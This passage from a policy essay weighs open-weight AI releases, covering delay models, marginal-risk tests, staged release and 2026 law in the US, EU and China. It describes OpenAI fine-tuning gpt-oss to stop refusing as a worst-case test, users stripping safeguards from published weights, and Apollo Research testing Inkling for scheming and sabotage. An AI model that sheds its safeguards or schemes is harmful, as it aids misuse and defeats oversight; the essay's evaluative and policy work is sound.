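Defenders are also easier to identify in biology than in software. So many people maintain software, many of them unpaid, that no AI company could check them all. Far fewer institutions develop vaccines or run public health laboratories, and governments already know who they are. A developer could give these institutions a powerful model privately, so publishing the weights would help them little while greatly increasing what strangers can do.

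Amodei's argument is a forecast, and parts of it could be wrong. An attacker must also do laboratory work, which a language model can explain but not perform. Some defences can be put in place before a pathogen appears. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can stockpile protective masks and improve ventilation in public buildings. Doing more of this in advance reduces the attacker's head start, whichever models are public.

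There is little direct evidence about what open models can do for such an attacker. The most useful test is probably still the one OpenAI ran in August 2025 on deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss. The result was reassuring about the models of the time.

The gpt-oss result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. If open models trail closed ones by a year or less, the best of them are probably more capable overall than Claude Opus 4, the May 2025 model for which Anthropic couldn't rule out significant help with biological weapons. Anthropic didn't establish that Opus 4 could give such help, and a model can improve at programming without improving at virology. But that result is no reason to assume that Kimi K3 is safe, since K3 is newer and has more than 20 times as many weights as gpt-oss.

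### Whom does withholding delay?

Developers usually withhold a model to gain time, and Commey asks who has to wait. A foreign intelligence agency can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train its own model on the closed model's answers or use a rival product. A small organisation that wants to defend itself often has none of these options, so withholding may delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop.

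Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, $\lambda$, which measures how quickly its members find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. In any short period $dt$, a member who still lacks a substitute has a chance $\lambda\,dt$ of getting one. The average wait is then $1/\lambda$, and the chance of still having no substitute at time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. In the main example, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

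Let $q$ be the ability that the model gives to someone who has it. If the developer withholds the model, a member of the group has an expected ability of $q(1-e^{-\lambda t})$ at time $t$, because only some members have found a substitute by then. If the developer publishes it, everyone has $q$ from the start. The gain from release is the difference:

$$\Delta C(t) = q - q\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

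With $q$ equal to 1 for everybody, the gains are as follows.

| Group | Rate per year | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from a release than sophisticated adversaries do at every date, because defenders would otherwise have waited longer for access. Opportunists, who would misuse a free model but wouldn't go to the trouble of stealing one or finding a reseller, gain the most, because withholding the model keeps it from them almost completely.

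The defenders' advantage over sophisticated adversaries is fragile. Commey's main example assumes that the model is slightly more useful to adversaries ($q$ = 1.10) than to defenders ($q$ = 0.95). Release adds more to the adversaries for roughly the first seven months, but after one year the gain is 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the advantage reverses. With equal usefulness and substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders. This might happen in biology if developers gave vaccine laboratories private access and attackers had trouble finding a substitute.

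Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but another developer often publishes an equally good model, which gives every group a substitute on the same day. If that happens six months after a company decides to keep its own model closed, the decision has delayed all three groups, including the opportunists, by at most six months. One company's decision therefore has less effect, good or bad, while its competitors keep publishing, and a decision by all of them to stop would have much more.

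### From delay to policy

Knowing who gains most doesn't settle whether to publish, because a unit of ability does different amounts of good or harm in different hands. In a simplified version of Commey's comparison, release is worthwhile by a given date if

$$\phi_D\,\Delta C_D > \phi_S\,\Delta C_S + \phi_O\,\Delta C_O + I$$

where $D$, $S$ and $O$ stand for defenders, sophisticated adversaries and opportunists. Each $\phi$ is the good or harm that a group does with one unit of ability, and $I$ is the expected cost of losses that nobody can reverse.

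If every $\phi$ is 1 and $I$ is zero, the one-year gains in the table make the left side 0.50 and the right side 1.39, so publishing does more harm than good even though defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm with each unit of gain, the right side falls to 0.49 and the two sides are almost equal. The answer depends heavily on the opportunists, whom the argument about delay leaves out.

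In a fuller version, Commey adds other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and compares four policies over time. Commey then calculates which policy is best for each of 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy is best, for a middle range of inputs and a wider one.

| Policy | Best in middle range | Best in wider range |
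|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access through a service | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each policy is best for some values in the ranges that Commey chose to try. The share of cases in which each one is best depends on those ranges, so these shares aren't probabilities. Widening the ranges brings controlled access almost level with safeguarded open weights.

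The result depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. In the quarter of the middle range with the least opportunistic misuse, controlled access comes out ahead only 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest.

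Safeguarded open weights may also look better in this comparison than they should. Commey's main example assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though one skilled user can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. Loui's attackers didn't even need an altered model, because they could ask again. If safeguards deter much less misuse than Commey assumes, publishing weights with safeguards has nearly the same effect as publishing them without.

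Irreversible losses can reverse the ranking by themselves. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model, so withholding this one does nothing to weaken it. Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of release to everybody else, after subtracting ordinary misuse. At a discount rate $\rho$, a benefit that continues indefinitely is worth $B/\rho$ today, so release is better only if

$$B > \rho\,I$$

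Commey sets $\rho$ at 0.35. As an invented example, publishing a model might bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year but add a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss $I$ is then $10 billion, and the threshold is 0.35 times that, or $3.5 billion. The benefit is below the threshold, so it is better to withhold the model. If the added chance is 0.5%, the threshold falls to $1.75 billion and it is better to publish. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of such a catastrophe precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

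No one has measured most of the other inputs either. Commey lists six missing inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how many attackers become active only because a model is free, and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are illustrative, so they aren't evidence that defenders wait longer.

### Hacking, biology and abuse

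In hacking, attackers are probably gaining more than defenders from wide access at the moment, mainly by attacking organisations that neglect their systems. If the next open model is about as good as the ones people already have, withholding it would hinder attackers very little, and defenders whom the closed providers refuse would lose an alternative. The case for delaying release is stronger when a model can find many flaws that existing open models miss, because system owners can use the delay to make repairs that will still protect them after the model comes out.

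The case for withholding dangerous abilities is stronger in biology than in hacking. A model could speed up an attack more than a defence, the main defenders could get access privately, and a single successful attack might kill millions of people. Filtering the training data is also more practical in biology, so a developer may be able to withhold those abilities and still publish the model. It is uncertain whether any open model yet gives an attacker that much help.

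For some harms, such as synthetic images of child sexual abuse, defenders have little use for the models attackers use. Investigators may learn something from running the altered image models that produce these images, but that benefit is far smaller than the harm.

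## How should a release be judged, and can governments enforce the judgement?

The case for publishing a model's weights depends on what the model can do, so someone has to judge each model before its release. They need a baseline for comparison and a way to make developers follow the decision. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose.

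### Compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the marginal-risk test, which assesses how much risk open models add to what already exists. The assessor describes the threat, estimates the risk without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Many earlier studies had shown only that an open model could help with something harmful, such as writing a fraudulent email. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to earlier research on misuse and found much of it too incomplete to show what open models had added.

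A release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. A model that explains how to pick a common lock adds very little, because anyone can watch a video, but one that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software in ten minutes may add a lot. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what people already have.

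The result depends on the baseline. A fair baseline is the help that a misuser can actually get, including from closed models whose safeguards people have learned to bypass. Even if an open model is no more capable than a closed one that anybody can rent, it may give a misuser more help, because the closed model refuses some requests and its owner can close the account of someone who keeps asking.

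### Eight acceptable releases

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. This can easily happen when developers compare each new model with the previous one.

Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores at most 4 points more than the best downloadable model on a test of dangerous ability. Experts put the start of serious danger at 60 points, and the best downloadable model scores 30. If $C_n$ is the score of the $n$th release and $m$ is the largest permitted step, the rule and its consequence are

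$$C_n - C_{n-1} \le m \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_n \le C_0 + nm$$

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Result | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 4 | Pass | 4 |
| Fourth | 46 | 4 | Pass | 16 |
| Seventh | 58 | 4 | Pass | 28 |
| Eighth | 62 | 4 | Pass | 32 |

If the leading developers between them publish a stronger model every six weeks, their models will pass the danger threshold in under a year without any developer breaking the rule.

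The marginal-risk test gives the right answer for each of these releases. The eighth adds only 4 points to what people could do the day before. But nobody decides whether a score of 62 is acceptable. The baseline also never falls, because nobody can recall a published model. If one careless developer publishes a model that scores 70, every careful developer can then do the same and truthfully report that their model adds nothing.

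One solution is to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, or with no AI at all. Another is to set a ceiling that no release may exceed, whatever is already available. With a ceiling of 60, the eighth release would fail. But a ceiling works only if nearly everyone respects it, because one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals keep publishing. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for one developer that can't influence the others, but a poor one for a group of developers or governments that could stop together.

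### How dangerous could OpenAI make gpt-oss?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss with both a danger level and existing models. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its abilities, and then trained it further in biology and hacking.

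The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

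The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. No version of it beat o3, and none of the models tested could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

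OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because Wallace and colleagues concluded that it would add little to what open models could do. They hadn't retrained the competing open models in the same way, so those models probably looked weaker than an attacker could make them, which would exaggerate what gpt-oss added. But gpt-oss could also have looked safer than it was because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

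Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. This would be hard to notice with their own tests, some of which had margins of error several points wide. A gain of 4 points over the previous best model might not show up.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* criticises the gpt-oss decision for relying on a shifting standard and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. The criticism of the shifting standard is fair. The criticism about oversight is slightly harsh, since SecureBio took part in the testing and METR gave feedback, but neither could have stopped the release.

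### Has anyone else done this?

Casper and colleagues found only one such test, OpenAI's, in the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none described a staged release. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't rely on unreported tests. According to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

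OpenAI didn't repeat the full study for its next open release. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that OpenAI fine-tuned these models from gpt-oss without additional biology or hacking data, so it relied on its earlier results. That is sensible for a small change to the same model, as long as the methods available to attackers haven't improved much since.

In July 2026, a second developer, the American company Thinking Machines, reported such a test of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. One, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage, so the tests covered loss of control as well as misuse. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open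 models.

This seems to have been a milder attack than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not to become better at biology or hacking. The company's decision also rested mainly on marginal risk. It says that not advancing the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound might make existing abilities easier to use. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next.

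### What the November 2026 framework asks for

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines the two kinds of test. Under it, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how much harm society could withstand. The risk is too high when the first three together could cause more harm than society could withstand. Tse and colleagues want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't add controls to it later.

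Before release, the developer should simulate every realistic kind of tampering, including fine-tuning the model, merging it with others and cutting out parts of the network. It should compare the results with existing tools, and repeat the relevant tests whenever it materially changes the data, the training or the form of release. The model then goes into one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
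|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or limits access while it evaluates full release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends the release |

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more customers got access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

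To address the problem of small steps, the framework includes a periodic review in which developers consider whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. But the boundaries between zones depend on "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Models well below the best closed ones also need only a simplified evaluation. This brings back the problem of the moving baseline, because a model well below the best of 2028 may be more dangerous than anything available in 2026. The red lines should catch such a model, but only if somebody tests it thoroughly enough to notice that it has crossed one.

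Judging a release by what society can withstand is also difficult because countries differ in how well prepared they are. A country with good hospitals and well-maintained computer systems may cope with a model that would seriously damage a less prepared one, but a release reaches both on the same day. Releases must therefore either be limited to what the least prepared country can withstand or expose that country to a risk that others chose.

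Developers follow the framework voluntarily. A company that thinks its rivals will publish anyway has little reason to suspend a release, which is why many people look to governments.

### July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to the Atlantic Council, the model ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a historic opportunity.

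American officials were less pleased. Reports soon appeared that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*). In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. He added that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions.

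On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter against restrictions. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported the same day that the two leading American laboratories took the opposite side. The next day, the United States and China were among 21 Asia-Pacific economies that endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*. That phrase is vague enough to suit governments that want to promote open models as well as those that want to control them.

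Nvidia's letter in favour of open weights followed on 24 July, and PPC Land counted 77 signatories. OpenAI signed despite its reported position earlier that week, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

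### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such a ban wouldn't address his fears. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than the United States has, which could happen without any open release. The most dangerous model of this kind might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, and barring American companies from using Kimi K3 wouldn't prevent that. Open weights may increase the other risks he fears, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, but law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so a ban on business use wouldn't stop them.

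In the statement, Anthropic also says governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop smuggling. It supports government action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Chip controls would probably slow the training of Chinese models, but they may also encourage Chinese companies to publish the models they do train. A chip shortage gave Moonshot a reason to publish Kimi K3. A provider may notice when somebody collects millions of answers from its model to distill it, but proving afterwards where a published model's abilities came from is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that methods for tracing a model's ancestry have largely neglected distillation.

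Mandatory testing is most directly relevant to open release. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. Filters and monitoring might make a closed model with the same abilities safe enough to release, so the same test could allow the closed model and block the open one.

Amodei supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Discussing this position on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a release test covered hacking and had a strict pass mark, the strongest open models might soon fail it. Amodei's position could eventually have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models, though it isn't a ban on open weights as a category.

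Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China doesn't want AI-assisted biological weapons either. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) adds that open models make cooperation easier, since researchers in any country can examine the same weights without having to trust one another. But they can do this only after the weights are published, when it is too late to stop the release. Testing a model before release means showing unpublished weights to someone, which requires as much trust as testing a closed model.

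### What could a ban reach?

In the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. "Ban" can refer to several measures, each of which would leave a different gap.

| American measure | What it could stop | What it would leave |
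|---|---|---|
| Forbidding official use of Chinese models | Use by agencies and perhaps contractors | Private use |
| Forbidding American sites and hosts to offer them | Easy downloads and rented access in the United States | Foreign sites and saved copies |
| Forbidding businesses to use them | Most open commercial use | Criminals and companies abroad |
| Putting developers on the Entity List | Exports to them, such as chips | Use of models they have published |
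| Forbidding American developers to publish weights | New American releases | New Chinese releases |

Even a ban on business use would be hard to define and enforce. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to an American company that already runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to an altered version that somebody later hosts in Europe. The government would have to decide how much Chinese ancestry makes a model Chinese, and then detect that ancestry. Configuration files revealed the origin of Rakuten's model, but a developer that wanted to hide a model's origin could change them. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the models on a site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and models made by merging several others would still be a problem.

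Bans on software can work when the product depends on its maker, but a downloaded model keeps working after a ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States or sending updates to existing customers. The program soon lost much of its value because it needed updates to recognise new threats.

A ban would still put off casual misusers, who rarely go looking for foreign download sites. Moonshot might also lose its agreements with large American hosts, which would give the company less reason to publish its next model. But the ban would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people in other countries already have.

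A government has the most power over future releases by companies in its own country. The strongest open models are Chinese, so Beijing is currently better placed than Washington to stop the next ones from being released.

### The law in December 2026

**United States.** In early June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework they presented on 4 August covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model, during which even the company's employees have limited access to it. The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.

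Chinese open models are therefore exempt, as The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* reports. They were left out because the system relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that limits on the use of Chinese models are the subject of separate negotiations. Officials were also considering whether to extend the reviews to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. For now, the system reviews only models that their owners can withdraw, and open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, remain exempt.

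An earlier administration had issued a rule to control exports of model weights, but it covered only unpublished ones. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule in May 2025, as Gomes notes.

The proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act wouldn't ban anything either. It would promote American open models and require the Commerce Department to report publicly on how models from "foreign adversaries" compare with them in adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on 1 September, but both chambers still have to pass it. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the bill praises openness while publicising the risks of foreign models but not American ones.

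**European Union.** The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes. Under Article 53, they needn't prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

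$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights in use} \times \text{fragments of training text}$$

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about $3.8\times10^{25}$, nearly four times the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold if it were trained on 16 trillion fragments, about as many as Meta used in 2024. The strongest open models therefore probably don't qualify for the exemption. Moonshot's licence may also disqualify Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with special conditions for very large users.

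The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Tse and colleagues add that someone who changes a model significantly can become legally responsible as its provider. But the Commission's rough guide for a significant change is a third of the computing used for the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, this can achieve little more than taking down the official download.

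China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts already public technology and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

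Even with simpler licensing, the ministry could apparently have a say before a developer published a new model covered by the rules. Models that are already public would stay free. One of the draft's stated aims is to prevent misuse. The draft hasn't ended open releases so far, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Waiting for the first harm

Alexander expects governments to ban open weights eventually, but he doesn't think safety advocates should fight for a ban now. His main reason is that people resent even small burdens while a danger is still approaching, then demand drastic action once it has hurt somebody. He therefore wants advocates to press for early action only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He thinks that is true of an AI takeover but not of crime committed with open models. He also thinks that fighting the companies behind the July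 letter would use up all the advocates' political influence and still fail, and that supporters of open weights deserve the chance to try and might turn out to be right.

The main objection to a ban is that it can't recall earlier releases, and this includes models released while politicians are still debating. If the danger doubles every $d$ months and the ban comes $t$ months after the first harm, the best public model will be $2^{t/d}$ times as dangerous as the best one at the time of that harm. If the danger doubles every six months and the debate lasts a year, it will be four times as dangerous.

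Alexander's own numbers give governments more time to act than this might suggest. Going from biological attacks that are twice as effective to ones that are a thousand times as effective is a factor of 500, or about nine doublings. That would take roughly four and a half years if each doubling took six months, or 18 months if each took two.

They need an attack early in that period to react to, however. If AI-assisted attacks occurred once every five years on average, the chance of none during the whole period would be

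$$e^{-4.5/5} \approx 41\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{-1.5/5} \approx 74\%$$

for the slower and faster doublings respectively. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that better AI would probably make attacks more frequent, and that hacking will get the public's attention first in any case.

The rise in AI-assisted hacking in the autumn of 2026 partly tested that answer. The American framework still exempts open models, and the Chinese draft exempts those already published. The damage may not yet be large enough to count as Alexander's first foreshock. But if governments react more slowly than he expects, more capable models will be in circulation when they act.

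Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy for harms that begin small and grow, like fraud and most hacking, but a poor one where the first successful attack might cause a pandemic. Requiring developers to test models for biological risks before release would be a modest exception to a policy of waiting. Alexander might not object, because he is willing to support policies that restrict open weights if they are good for other reasons and their supporters admit the restriction.

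### Who tests the testers?

Anyone who can block a model's release has power over the company that wants to release it and everyone who would have used it. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the American framework covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House doesn't plan to publish the thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the strongest models. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

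A company can't easily tell from this whether the government is treating it like its competitors, and the public can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its owner. The government also gets to examine the strongest models before other people can use them, and the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. The reviews are voluntary, but officials have other ways to apply pressure, such as the order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

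Testing can also strengthen the largest companies. David Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules protect established companies from competitors. If a thorough worst-case test cost $2 million, it would add 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million model and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would remove most of this burden. Whoever set the exemption would decide which companies had to pay for testing, and would have to resist lobbying from both sides.

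Some of these problems have ordinary remedies, such as published criteria, a deadline for each decision and written reasons that a company can challenge in court. Open weights provide an extra check on a tester that is too lenient, because anyone can repeat the test once the model is public. A blocked model stays private, so to challenge a tester that is too strict, the developer would need the right to take the weights to a second tester, preferably one that doesn't answer to the same government.

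## Can power be shared without publishing the weights?

A developer can give other people some control over a model without immediately publishing its weights. It can publish them later, lend them to a few institutions, or let outsiders examine the model in its offices. What outsiders gain depends on who can use the model, inspect its inner workings, modify it, monitor its use, and revoke access.

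| Arrangement | Use | Inspect | Modify | Monitor | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Customers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer or its government |
| Staged release, before publication | Testers, then customers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer or its government |
| Early hosted access for defenders | Chosen defenders | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer or its government |
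| Download for approved researchers | Approved researchers | Approved researchers | Approved researchers | Developer, in part | Nobody, once a copy leaks |
| Delayed release, after the delay | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Split or hardware-locked model | Approved users | Approved users, in part | Approved users, in part | Developer, in part | Developer |
| Access for several institutions | Those institutions | Auditors | Developer | Several institutions | Developer or its government, unless a law prevents it |
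| Several government suppliers | Government | Depends on the contract | Each supplier | Government and suppliers | Each supplier, for its own model |
| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Staff and customers | Evaluators, in part | Developer | Developer and evaluators | Developer |
| Public computing power | Approved users | Approved users, if the model is open | Approved users, if the model is open | Operator | Operator, for the computers only |
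| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |

In most of these arrangements, the developer or a government can still cut people off. Where neither can, nobody can stop an altered copy.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches for problems before publishing the weights. By Commey's count, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day their developers announced them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights.

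During the hosted stage, a developer can learn what people are likely to do with the model once they can download it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could let customers fine-tune the model through its service, with few restrictions on their data, so that it sees realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. This should reveal careless misuse fairly well, but it will probably reveal less about people planning serious harm, who can wait a few weeks for the weights and work unobserved.

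Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to reconsider, but outsiders gain no independence from the developer until the last stage. That stage is an ordinary open release, with the usual problem that people can alter their copies.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give a dangerous model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Commey, who also modelled whom withholding delays, works out when this gives defenders a real head start. They must finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If $m$ is the rate at which defenders deploy, $s$ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and $w$ the length of the window in years, the chance of success is

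$$P = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)w}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take six months on average to deploy, so $m$ is 2, and the window lasts half a year. Both figures are illustrative. With the adversaries' rate of 0.95 from Commey's main example,

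$$P = \frac{2}{2.95}\left(1-e^{-1.475}\right) \approx 0.68 \times 0.77 \approx 52\%$$

| Average time to deploy | Adversaries' rate per year | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.95 | 11 days | 6% |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 1 year | 64% |
| 6 months | 0.95 | No limit | 68% |
| 2 months | 0.95 | 6 months | 84% |
| 2 years | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

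Extending the window from six months to forever adds 16 percentage points, while deploying three times as fast adds 32. The last row is Commey's example of a window that looks generous but achieves very little. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the public release to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, as well as a date.

In Commey's main example, where defenders deploy slightly faster ($m$ = 2.5), the best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum. Commey warns against reading that figure as a recommendation. The policy also scores only slightly better than publishing safeguarded weights at once (−1.07 against −1.11), while permanently controlled access scores −1.46.

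The formula leaves out defenders who weren't selected. If the selected defenders run half of the exposed systems and have a 52% chance of finishing in time, on average about a quarter of the exposed systems will be safe when the window closes. A small hospital outside the programme gets the model on the same day as its attackers. Somebody also has to watch the selected defenders, because a person who uses a powerful model to find a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues want several parties to monitor this work.

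Defenders can also share what a model finds without sharing the model. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect software flaws found with AI, verify them, and pass the most urgent to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

For emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, Commey suggests that providers create a mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A critical organisation could instead keep a private copy of a capable model on its own servers, but the provider couldn't monitor it, and someone could steal it.

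### Tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes to match openness to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank's medical data does. Others could experiment in a sandbox, using the model without getting the weights.

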